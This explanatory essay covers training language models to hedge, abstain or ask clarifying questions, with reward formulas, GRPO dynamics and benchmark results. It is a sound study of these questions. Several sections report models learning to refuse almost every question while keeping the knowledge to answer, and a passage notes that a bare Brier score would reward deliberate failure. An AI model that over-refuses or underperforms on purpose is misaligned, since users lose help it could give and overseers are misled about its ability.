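A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another, so it isn't enough to set a threshold for answering. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. A hedged answer then beats no answer when the model is more than 56 per cent sure, and a confident answer beats a hedged one above 91 per cent. If the model couldn't hedge, it would do better not to answer whenever it was less than 75 per cent sure. Hedging lets it give useful answers between 56 and 75 per cent, and keeps it from sounding too certain between 75 and 91 per cent.

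A model can also give a less specific answer that it is more likely to get right. For example, a model that must be more than 75 per cent sure before it answers might be 5 per cent sure that a birthday is 30 September but 90 per cent sure that it falls in the autumn. It can then say "sometime in autumn". Grice's speaker did the same by saying that a friend lived "somewhere in the South of France". Kalai and colleagues define good behaviour as giving the most useful reply that the model is sufficiently sure of.

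AA-Omniscience gives no credit for partial knowledge. Its grading instructions include a question about who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment. One sample reply says that the model doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, and a user could check two names in a minute, but the reply counts as not attempted. An answer of "25" to a question whose answer is 24.8 counts as partially correct, which also adds nothing to the net score. Tuning a model to this test would therefore not encourage either kind of answer.

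Long answers need hedges more than short ones because each claim has its own chance of being wrong. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 36 per cent. A threshold of 75 per cent for the whole text would suppress a biography that is almost entirely right. Applying the threshold to each claim makes more sense, because the model can then state a birthplace it has high confidence in and omit or qualify a doubtful date.

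A hedge is only useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A model that adds "I think" to everything avoids the worst outcome in OpenAI's ranking, but its users can't tell which answers to check. Exact probabilities can sound absurd in conversation, as Kalai and colleagues show with the sentence "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Some users will copy an answer into a form or a program that has no room for a hedge. "I don't know" is safer for them, because a doubtful figure looks certain once the hedge is gone.

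## How can training reward "I don't know" without producing a model that never answers?

The safest approaches are to start from a model that already answers well, or to keep abstention out of training and decide afterwards which answers to replace with "I don't know". The obvious reward gives a point for a right answer, deducts points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. In some experiments, this reward has more than halved the number of wrong answers. In others, the model almost stopped answering within a few training steps, even on questions it could get right over 90% of the time.

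### One, nought or minus one

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the model has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. The model was trained with GRPO, which favours replies that score above the average for a group of replies to the same question.

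Suppose a group has two replies, one wrong and one "I don't know". If the reward only separates right answers from everything else, both score −1 and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the reward has a third value for "I don't know", that reply scores higher than the wrong one. In a larger group, "I don't know" scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. Given search results with each question, the original model got 49 per cent right and 44 per cent wrong. After training with the three-valued reward, it got 57 per cent right and 19 per cent wrong, and abstained on the other 24 per cent. With the two-valued reward, it got 60 per cent right and 40 per cent wrong, because it stopped abstaining. Without search results, the three-valued reward reduced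 wrong answers from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent, averaged over four question sets, while right answers fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again with search results:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score models by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which also counts an abstention as 0. If passing a question to a human expert were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2.

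Teaching by example can also make a model abstain too much. R-Tuning, an older method, finds questions that the model never gets right and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues used it to train Llama on the CRAG questions, then tested the model on school maths problems. It abstained on 91 per cent of them, although the original model had got 83 per cent right. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on only 3 per cent and got 85 per cent right.

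However, the three-valued reward failed badly in one test. The researchers normally used an AI judge to mark answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got none right. Such a checker can reject a right answer because of its wording, so answering earns less reward than it should.

### Why silence is easy to learn

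For example, suppose λ is 3, which puts the answering threshold at 75 per cent. The model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the hard half. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8.

| What the model answers | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Everything | −0.6 |
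| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the easy half | 0.3 |

The best policy is to answer only the easy half of the questions, but the model first has to learn which questions are easy. Until then, it can only adjust how often it answers, and answering less always raises its score. Before it learns the difference, it may be answering so rarely that it gets almost no evidence about which questions it would get right.

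With λ = 1, answering an easy question from the same set earns 0.8 points, answering a hard one loses 0.4, and answering everything earns 0.2 per question on average. A model that can't tell the easy half from the hard half therefore does better by answering every question than by answering none.

### Why the pull back to the original model fails

Che and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent training from producing a model that never answers.

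Let a be the probability that the model answers. It depends on an internal number v through a = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), and training adjusts v. If answering earns m points on average, the reward pushes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × m.

The factor a(1 − a) appears because changing v hardly changes a when a is already close to 0 or 1. The penalty for drifting pulls v back towards its starting value, v₀, in proportion to

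a(1 − a) × β × (v₀ − v),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both forces contain the same factor, so they fade together as the model stops answering.

Suppose the model in the example starts by answering 88 per cent of questions, so that v₀ is about 2, and β is 0.01. Once it answers only 1 per cent, v is about −4.6. Without the shared factor, the reward pushes v down with a strength of 0.6, and the penalty pulls it back up with a strength of 0.01 × 6.6, or about 0.07. If the model never learned to separate the halves, the reward and the penalty would balance only after v had fallen by 60, when the model would answer fewer than one question in 10^24.

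The model keeps moving towards never answering, though more and more slowly, and its average score rises from about −0.53 towards 0. A developer watching only the score would see steady improvement. They would see the problem if they also tracked coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model averages over what the trained model now does, so answers it has stopped giving hardly count. A reversed penalty, averaged over what the starting model did, would grow without limit as those answers disappeared. Che and colleagues calculate that the reversed penalty would preserve a small but useful rate of answering.

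### When the collapse happens

The collapse in their analysis needs three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The decisions for different questions depend on a shared signal of limited range.
- The model can choose to abstain during training.

Removing any one of these prevents it in the simplified models that Che and colleagues analyse. For example, if every question had its own v, training would raise v for the easy questions and lower it for the hard ones. With a shared signal, learning from the hard questions also makes the model answer fewer easy ones.

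The model can eventually recover, because it slowly learns which questions to answer from the few answers it still gives. But the recovery time grows exponentially with how sharply the signal must separate those questions from the rest, and a developer may run out of money or give up before then.

### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO adds another problem, because it takes the difference between each reply's score and the group's average and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose λ is 3 and a group has seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The average score is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so the wrong answer gets a training signal of about −2.6. If that one answer is right instead, the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the signal is about +2.6. The two signals are the same size, even though the wrong answer lost three points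 and the right one gained only one.

When answers are rare, GRPO behaves as if λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose, and the learned threshold falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of getting a question right, training pushes it to answer, although the reward was meant to make it abstain. When answers are common, the division affects the speed of learning but not the threshold, so training pushes the model to abstain. The answer rate on questions like this one settles at a level that depends on the group size, and a harsher penalty would not fix this.

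The model learns nothing from a group of replies that are all abstentions, because their scores are equal. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2 per cent of its groups of eight contain only abstentions. Some developers discard such groups and generate new ones. Che and colleagues proved that discarding them doesn't change how far the reward moves the model, on average, per reply generated. It only uses more replies for each training step.

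### Tests on language models

To test the theory on real models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with λ = 4.5, which set the answering threshold at about 82 per cent. Of the training questions, 80 per cent were ones the model got right 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90 per cent of the time. The model began each reply with a token that marked it as an answer or a refusal.

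They then tested the model on 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 100 per cent to less than 1 per cent within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right, so it had kept the knowledge but stopped using it.

In paired runs, the reward signal was removed from the hard questions while the rest of the training stayed the same. The model went on answering the easy questions, which is good evidence that the hard ones caused the collapse. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can't have been the cause, because these experiments didn't use it. In a separate test of that division, which trained only a small decision layer, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect when answers were rare, as the theory predicts.

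When allowed to abstain, the model with 7 billion parameters was more cautious at the start, answering only 51 per cent of the questions it could answer. Its answer rate also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.01 per cent for about 6,000 more. It recovered at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability of answering an easy question was back at 100 per cent, but the average was 65 per cent, so the model was still skipping many of them. This was a single run, and the smaller model did not recover in 8,000 steps.

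### The limits of the proof

The theorem covers a decision layer with four parameters. Che and colleagues extend it to models that write whole replies, but only if answers and refusals use separate parameters. The proof doesn't apply to transformers, the kind of network behind today's chat models, because they use the same parameters for both. The Qwen models are ordinary transformers and still collapsed, which suggests that the mechanism is more general than the proof.

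The experiments were still artificial in some ways. The tested models refused with a fixed first token, whereas a chat model has no such token and can express doubt in many wordings. Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the researchers chose the training mix so that answering everything would lose points.

That condition may be common in practice, however. When the factual test AA-Omniscience launched, only three of more than 36 leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Che and colleagues infer that training most of the others with λ = 1 would at first push them towards not answering. They assume that each model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cut-off, which may not be true of models that refuse for other reasons.

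### KARL: answer first, abstain later

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *KARL* and called it the "abstention trap". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with the three-valued reward. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on everything. With larger batches, its accuracy fell early in training, but less severely. Most of the groups that could teach the model about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earned the higher reward in those groups.

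KARL uses the model's group of replies to a question to estimate whether it knows the answer. If at least one reply is right, right answers earn 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The estimate changes as the model learns.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use KARL's reward, and the other half use a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a group of responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score 0 under the simpler reward, so the group doesn't push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining mistakes into abstentions.

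Both kinds of reward are needed in the first stage. With KARL's reward alone throughout training, the model got 36.0 per cent right, compared with 42.7 per cent for the full method. When the whole first stage rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining and didn't start again in the second stage. GRPO can only reward replies that the model writes, so a model can get stuck always answering or never answering.

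KARL tolerates frequent mistakes because it penalizes abstaining when at least one attempt in a group is correct. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer 94 per cent of the time, so KARL usually penalizes abstaining even though most attempts are wrong. This may be reasonable for a trivia game but would be a poor rule for questions about drug doses.

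### TIAR: a sliding reward

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the group in a less abrupt way. Let p be the share of right answers among the replies that attempt the question. The ideal reward for abstaining, they argue, is

1 − 2p,

which falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. A model that gets two out of eight attempts right would earn 0.5 for abstaining.

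Putting this reward directly into GRPO changed the average and spread of rewards that training uses to score every reply. On hard questions, this weakened the signal from the few right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. TIAR therefore first calculates the usual signals from the three-valued reward, then adds 1 − 2p to the signal for abstentions only.

TIAR's benefit over the plain three-valued reward is doubtful. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR did better at abstaining on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, about what chance would give. Its average accuracy was 72.6 per cent, against 72.7 for the plain reward. Pan and colleagues ran each version only once, and in another comparison they report an average of 67.1 per cent for the plain reward, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. They don't report coverage or the overall rate of wrong answers.

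The sliding reward also leaves the threshold at 50 per cent, because abstaining earns 1 − 2p, which is more than the average score for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below one half. Pan and colleagues mention a method by Wu and others that can move the threshold. The user sets a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above t.

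### AWA-RL: correcting a search agent

A model that searches the web before it answers has an extra incentive to abstain, because abstaining saves the work of searching. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained such an agent from Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When the reward for abstaining was only 0.05, the agent abstained on 99.9 per cent of questions and got none right. When it was 0, the agent got 49 per cent right and rarely abstained.

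On those terms, answering should earn more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 5 per cent. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which helps explain why the agent gave up anyway. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets a training signal of about 2.6 whether it earned 0.05 or 0.5. An agent that is still learning to search will produce many groups like that.

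The collapse disappeared when Zhang and colleagues first trained the agent on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching successfully. Even with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, the agent then abstained on only 44 per cent of questions. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When they made up 30 per cent of the data, an agent without the initial training on search examples abstained on 52 per cent of test questions, and an agent with it abstained on 2 per cent.

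AWA-RL sets a separate reward for abstaining on each question. It first measures p, the share of attempts that a model that never abstains gets right. Abstaining then earns 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If p is 0.3, answering earns 0.3 on average. Abstaining earns 0.7 when γ is 1, so the model does better to abstain, but only 0.21 when γ is 0.2, so it does better to answer. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the accuracy at which answering and abstaining earn the same reward from 50 to about 24.5 per cent.

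A second correction compares the abstention rate in each batch with the rate that these rewards imply. It lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains too often and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely. This makes the agent much less likely to collapse into always abstaining.

Measuring p takes an extra run through the training questions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that AWA-RL could make a model abstain more often on subjects it knows less about, such as minority cultures. Abstaining there is better than inventing an answer, but people who ask about those subjects would get less help.

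### Comparing the results

The following figures are percentages of all questions. The search agent's results are averages over three question sets, after training on the examples of successful searching.

| Model and questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with search results | Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 92.3 |
| | TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 76.0 |
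| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 94.0 |
| | Three-valued reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Before training | 23.0 | 44.5 | 67.5 |
| | Three-valued reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 17.0 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B search agent | No reward for abstaining | 55.2 | 43.6 | 98.8 |
| | Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 76.1 |
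| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 80.8 |

AWA-RL has the clearest advantage. It got about four percentage points more right than the fixed reward, with almost the same number of mistakes.

Whether KARL scores higher than the three-valued reward depends on the penalty for a mistake. With Llama, it does as long as the penalty is less than 1.5 times the gain from a right answer. With Qwen, the limit is about 0.75 times. When the penalty equals the gain (λ = 1), the Qwen model trained with the three-valued reward therefore scores higher than KARL's, although it answers only 17 per cent of the questions and most users would probably find it frustrating.

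The three-valued reward raised accuracy in Wei and colleagues' test with search results but lowered it in Gao and colleagues' tests. The difficulty of the questions is a likely reason for the difference. Before training, Llama was right on 53 per cent of the CRAG questions it attempted with search results, just above the 50 per cent threshold. On Natural Questions it was right on 41 per cent of its attempts, and Qwen on 34 per cent, so answering everything would lose points. Che and colleagues likewise suggest that search results may have protected TruthRL. They add that GRPO can't distort TruthRL's penalty because λ is already 1.

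The difficulty of the questions can't fully explain why some models stop answering. Without search results, Qwen was right on only 39 per cent of its attempts at CRAG, yet after TruthRL training it still answered a third of the questions. Pan and colleagues also used the three-valued reward with a batch size of 64, the setting that led Gao and colleagues' model to stop answering, and did not report a collapse. They trained on CRAG questions for only 20 steps.

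Results also appear to conflict on whether it helps to estimate what the model knows. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each question before training, then rewarded abstention on questions where none was right. Averaged over four question sets, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fixed estimate, which goes out of date as the model learns. KARL updates its estimate during training, but without its first stage, in which the model practises answering, it got 36.0 per cent right and 14.0 per cent wrong, hardly better than the plain reward's 34.9 and 11.5. Most of KARL's gain therefore seems to come from that first stage.

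### Confidence reports

A developer can also prevent the model from learning to stay silent by never giving it that option during training. Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every training question and report a probability, c, that the answer is right. Once people are using the model, the application compares c with a threshold and replaces answers that score below it with "I don't know".

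The Brier rule penalises a model's reported confidence, c, by (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If it reports 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.95 raises the penalty to about 0.27, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The average penalty is always lowest when the reported confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right.

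But the Brier rule alone would reward deliberate failure. A model that gives a nonsensical answer and reports 0 has no penalty at all, whereas an honest attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success has an average penalty of 0.21. The training score therefore needs a bonus for being right:

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

Che and colleagues show that α should be greater than 1, and they use 2. The honest attempt then scores 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39 on average, while the deliberate failure scores 1. An earlier method called RLCR uses a similar score with a bonus of exactly 1. With that bonus, a model that gets everything wrong and reports 0 confidence has no incentive to start improving.

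In one simulated setting with an 82 per cent threshold, the best policy answered 47 per cent of questions. A model trained to choose when to abstain answered none, while one trained on confidence reports answered 44 per cent. During training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's coverage rose from 47 to about 80 per cent and its accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. The larger model reached 98 per cent coverage and 94 per cent accuracy in a single run. Che and colleagues don't report how many of the answers above the threshold were wrong.

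The average Brier penalty fell to 0.22 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one. These low penalties may come more from better answers than from any skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a model that is right 69 per cent of the time and reports 69 per cent confidence in every answer would have a penalty of about 0.21.

Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will still give false answers, even if it reports its confidence honestly. A confidence threshold, below which the model doesn't answer, deals with this if the reported confidence is accurate, and developers can change the threshold without retraining. The same model could answer a programmer when it is 10 per cent sure and a nurse only when it is 95 per cent sure.

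Training has to score a model's confidence reports at every level, including those that would lead it to abstain anyway. In one simulation, Che and colleagues gave all reports below the 0.75 threshold the same score. The learned confidence drifted up to 0.7499. With a stronger pull towards the starting model, it crossed the threshold, so the model answered questions it should have skipped.

The researchers also used a small extra layer to read confidence from their language models' internal state, and they haven't tested whether the method works when the model has to state a probability in its reply. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. They also graded answers with fixed rules, and an AI judge that gives credit for hedged answers would make the model's confidence reports less honest.

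Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and train only a small network to predict whether it will succeed, as Davidov and colleagues did. On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5 got 43 per cent right when it answered everything. When the method stopped it on 90 per cent of the problems, 91 per cent of the remaining answers were right. Out of 100 problems, that is about nine right answers and one wrong one. The language model can't learn to refuse everything, because it isn't trained further. But it also doesn't learn to express doubt, so an answer that barely passes the threshold sounds as certain as any other unless the application also shows the network's estimate.

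## When should a model ask a question instead of answering?

A model should ask a question when a wrong guess would, on average, cause the user more trouble than answering the question. If one reading of the request is almost certainly right, or the user could easily spot and fix a mistake, the model should answer and state its assumption. Older chat models almost never asked, and newer ones ask much more often in some settings than in others. People tend to like being asked, but they then check the answer less carefully.

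### What a question is worth

Suppose a request has several possible meanings and the model's best guess is right with probability p. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs L (the penalty written as λ in the answering threshold). Guessing is then worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average. Asking costs c, which covers the user's effort and the delay. If the user's reply settles the matter and the model then answers correctly, asking is worth 1 − c. That beats guessing when

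c < (1 − p)(1 + L).

Decision theorists call the right-hand side the value of information. It is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess, which is the value of the right answer plus the damage the wrong answer does.

Here are three cases with c at 0.2. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Request | p | L | Value of the information | Average score for guessing | Score for asking |
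|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| The Giants' roster | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| An irreversible payment to "Sam" | 0.95 | 20 | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.8 |

The model should guess that the user means Rochester, New York, and state that assumption, but it should ask which Giants the user means. It should also ask before making the payment, even though it is more confident about which Sam the user means than about which Rochester. With a penalty of 20, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of the recipient to pay without asking.

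A question may remove only some of the doubt. If it raises the chance of a right answer from p to q, it is worth asking when (q − p)(1 + L) is greater than c. Asking a Giants fan which season they mean might raise the chance from 0.4 to 0.45, which is worth 0.06, too little to justify the interruption. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) likewise warn in *CLAIM* that a question about a minor detail can leave the answer as unsatisfactory as before. If someone wants a coffee shop recommendation, the model should ask which city before it asks what coffee they like.

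### Alternatives to a bare question

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model to weigh the same things without numbers. The model should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask only if the detail is still unclear. If it remembers that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, it should give that team's roster. With p at 0.95, the value of asking falls from 0.72 to 0.06.

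OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask which Rochester the user means. The model should list the colleges in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. Stating the assumption keeps L low, because the user can see the mistake at once. If the model left out the state, the user might rely on the wrong list and L might be 2. The information would then be worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the model should ask.

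A model can also answer for every likely meaning. OpenAI accepts this for the Giants, but three full rosters would come to more than a hundred names, and most users would rather answer a clarifying question. Answering for every meaning works better when each answer takes only a few words.

The model can also start work while it waits for a reply, which shortens the delay and so lowers c. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start so that the user can correct it while the model works, but this only helps if the user is watching.

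For actions with consequences, OpenAI says the model should announce the steps that the request logically requires and carry on, but get approval for steps the request doesn't clearly imply. When it asks the user to confirm something sensitive or irreversible, it should say what it will send and to whom, because a user who sees only "Shall I go ahead?" can't tell if a payment is going to the wrong person.

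Sometimes nobody is available to answer a model's question. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to translate code into JavaScript and output only code. OpenAI counts asking where the code will run as a violation, and a program that expects code couldn't use the question. In the approved reply, the model states its assumption in a code comment.

OpenAI's Valentine's card example is less convincing. When a user wants help with a card for their husband, OpenAI says the model should ask about tone and shared memories, and that a generic card is a violation. But the same section says the model should usually attempt the task and mention what would improve the result. A four-line draft with two questions underneath would follow that advice and give the user something to react to.

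### Missing facts

The calculation depends on p, and models can badly overestimate it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out a fact needed for the answer. Underspecified requests are harder to detect. The name "Giants" suggests several teams, but when a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, nothing in the question shows that the child's weight is missing, so a model can assume an average weight and answer confidently.

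*RPCBench* (2026) reports that in requests for recommendations, models on average detected only 10 per cent of the problems caused by missing or ambiguous requirements, compared with 63 to 77 per cent of other flaws, such as requirements that the available data couldn't support.

One way to detect an unclear request is to have several models answer it. If their answers differ widely in meaning, the request may call for a clarifying question. Yang and colleagues use this signal to prepare training data. However, models can disagree about a clear question because some of them don't know the answer, and they can agree on an unclear one because they all made the same assumption about a missing detail, such as a child's weight. Yang and colleagues therefore also check the request for missing information, and another model decides when the two checks conflict.

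### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. Most models recognized roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when told to answer, they asked a clarifying question in at most about 5 per cent of replies, and even less often when given Wikipedia passages with the question.

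These figures probably overstate how well the models could detect ambiguity. Most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from overusing that label. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It correctly labelled roughly 90 per cent of the clear questions but only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

The test may also exaggerate how badly the models behaved. The instructions told them to answer, and a reply that named all three actresses would have counted as an answer, even though it would have served the user well. A low rate of asking isn't always a fault either, since the human assistants studied by Shaikh and colleagues asked for clarification in only about 2 per cent of their turns.

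The newest model in Su and Cardie's test was GPT-4.1, which is now old. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. For each of 48 tasks, the researchers wrote six versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. They ran every model on these versions in four harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's tools and manages its steps. How often the agents asked the user something depended more on the harness than on the model. In three harnesses they asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of these runs, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6 per cent.

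The agents' questions were rarely about the rules. When the rules were missing, agents completed 77.5 per cent of tasks but broke at least one intended rule every time. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues used the same agent's results on the complete task to estimate the effect of full answers. They estimated that answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the rules were missing. Although an agent can hardly ask about a rule it has no sign of, it can ask before opening a protected file.

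*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on vague business requests and includes GPT-6 Astra among its models, reports very different results. When the agents could ask questions, they did so in 80 to 100 per cent of runs, and they asked their most useful questions first. When the test required them to ask before starting, they asked 1.4 to 3 times as many questions, but only 13.5 to 45.8 per cent of the added questions matched something the task needed, a lower share than for the questions they asked by choice. Requiring a model to ask questions is therefore a poor remedy for asking too little.

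A fair test of how well a model judges when to ask a question has to include clear requests as well as vague ones, so that needless questions count against the model. If every request is vague, a high rate of asking doesn't show good judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates can differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is needed.

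### Long reports

Questions are especially valuable before long tasks. A deep research agent may spend a long time searching and writing a report, and answering a question takes the user very little effort in comparison. Suppose that effort takes away a fiftieth of the report's value to the user, so c is 0.02. Even with L at only 0.2, the agent should ask unless it is more than 98 per cent sure what the user wants.

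In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at how three junior researchers reworded their requests to such an agent after seeing its first answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request included something the first had left out. The most common addition was scope, such as a time period or a place, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer.

They then removed the same kinds of detail from requests in existing tests and gave the edited requests to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents usually didn't notice that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. Reports met the original need clearly less well when the scope was removed or the technical terms were blurred, while removing preferences mattered less. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited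 sources supported the claims about as well as they had with the full requests. A user could therefore get a well-sourced report on the wrong question, and checking the sources wouldn't reveal the problem.

In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed the more serious gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. In those cases a question would probably have been better than an assumption, but the experiment didn't test what happened after an agent asked one.

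### Asking, answering or abstaining

A question is only useful if the model can use the reply. If the model can't answer under any reading of the request, the user has to reply to the question and still gets no answer.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's reply to an ambiguous question should depend on what the model knows. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Under the paper's rule, a model should ask which film the user means if it knows both answers, answer if it knows only one, and abstain if it knows neither.

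A model should decide whether to ask based on how many different answers a question could have, which may be fewer than the number of ways to read it. If a user asks how many players the Giants baseball team has on the field, the model doesn't need to ask whether they mean San Francisco or Tokyo, because the answer is nine either way.

To count the answers a model can give, Tang and colleagues use a method called CircleClar:

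1. The model lists all plausible answers to the request, several times over.
2. For each answer, it rewrites the request so that only that answer fits. For Holloway, this might be "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"
3. It answers each rewritten request several times.
4. The method keeps an answer only if the model returns to it often enough.

The last step removes many invented answers, but also a few good ones. In tests on factual questions with four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, CircleClar made the three-way choice better than the alternatives in most settings. Just putting the rule in the model's instructions brought little consistent improvement. The method needs many model calls per request, and it can't catch a false claim that the model repeats every time.

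Counting answers also doesn't account for how likely each reading is, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that knew the colleges in both Rochesters would have to ask, even if nine out of ten users meant the one in New York. The count is more useful as a first step, after which the model can estimate how likely each answer is and weigh the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a mistake.

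The rule also leaves out replies that avoid the choice. A model that knows both actors can name them in one sentence, which is quicker for the user than answering a question. A model that knows only the 2016 film should name the film along with Johansson. Otherwise, a user thinking of the 1967 film gets a wrong answer with no sign that it refers to a different film.

### How users react

People will answer many questions if the questions seem useful. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), crowd workers using a product search system answered an average of 11.4 questions per product. Half of them later said they were willing to answer between six and ten. Crowd workers are paid for their time, though, so an ordinary shopper would probably give up sooner.

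The kind of question also matters. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) studied clicks on clarifying questions in a web search engine. General questions such as "what would you like to know about…?", which leave the user to define the problem, were common but got relatively few clicks. By contrast, a study of question-and-answer websites described in *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) found that original posters were very likely to answer questions about which of several things they meant. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, warn that badly worded questions can frustrate and confuse people.

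A good question can have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant recommended one that would take two.

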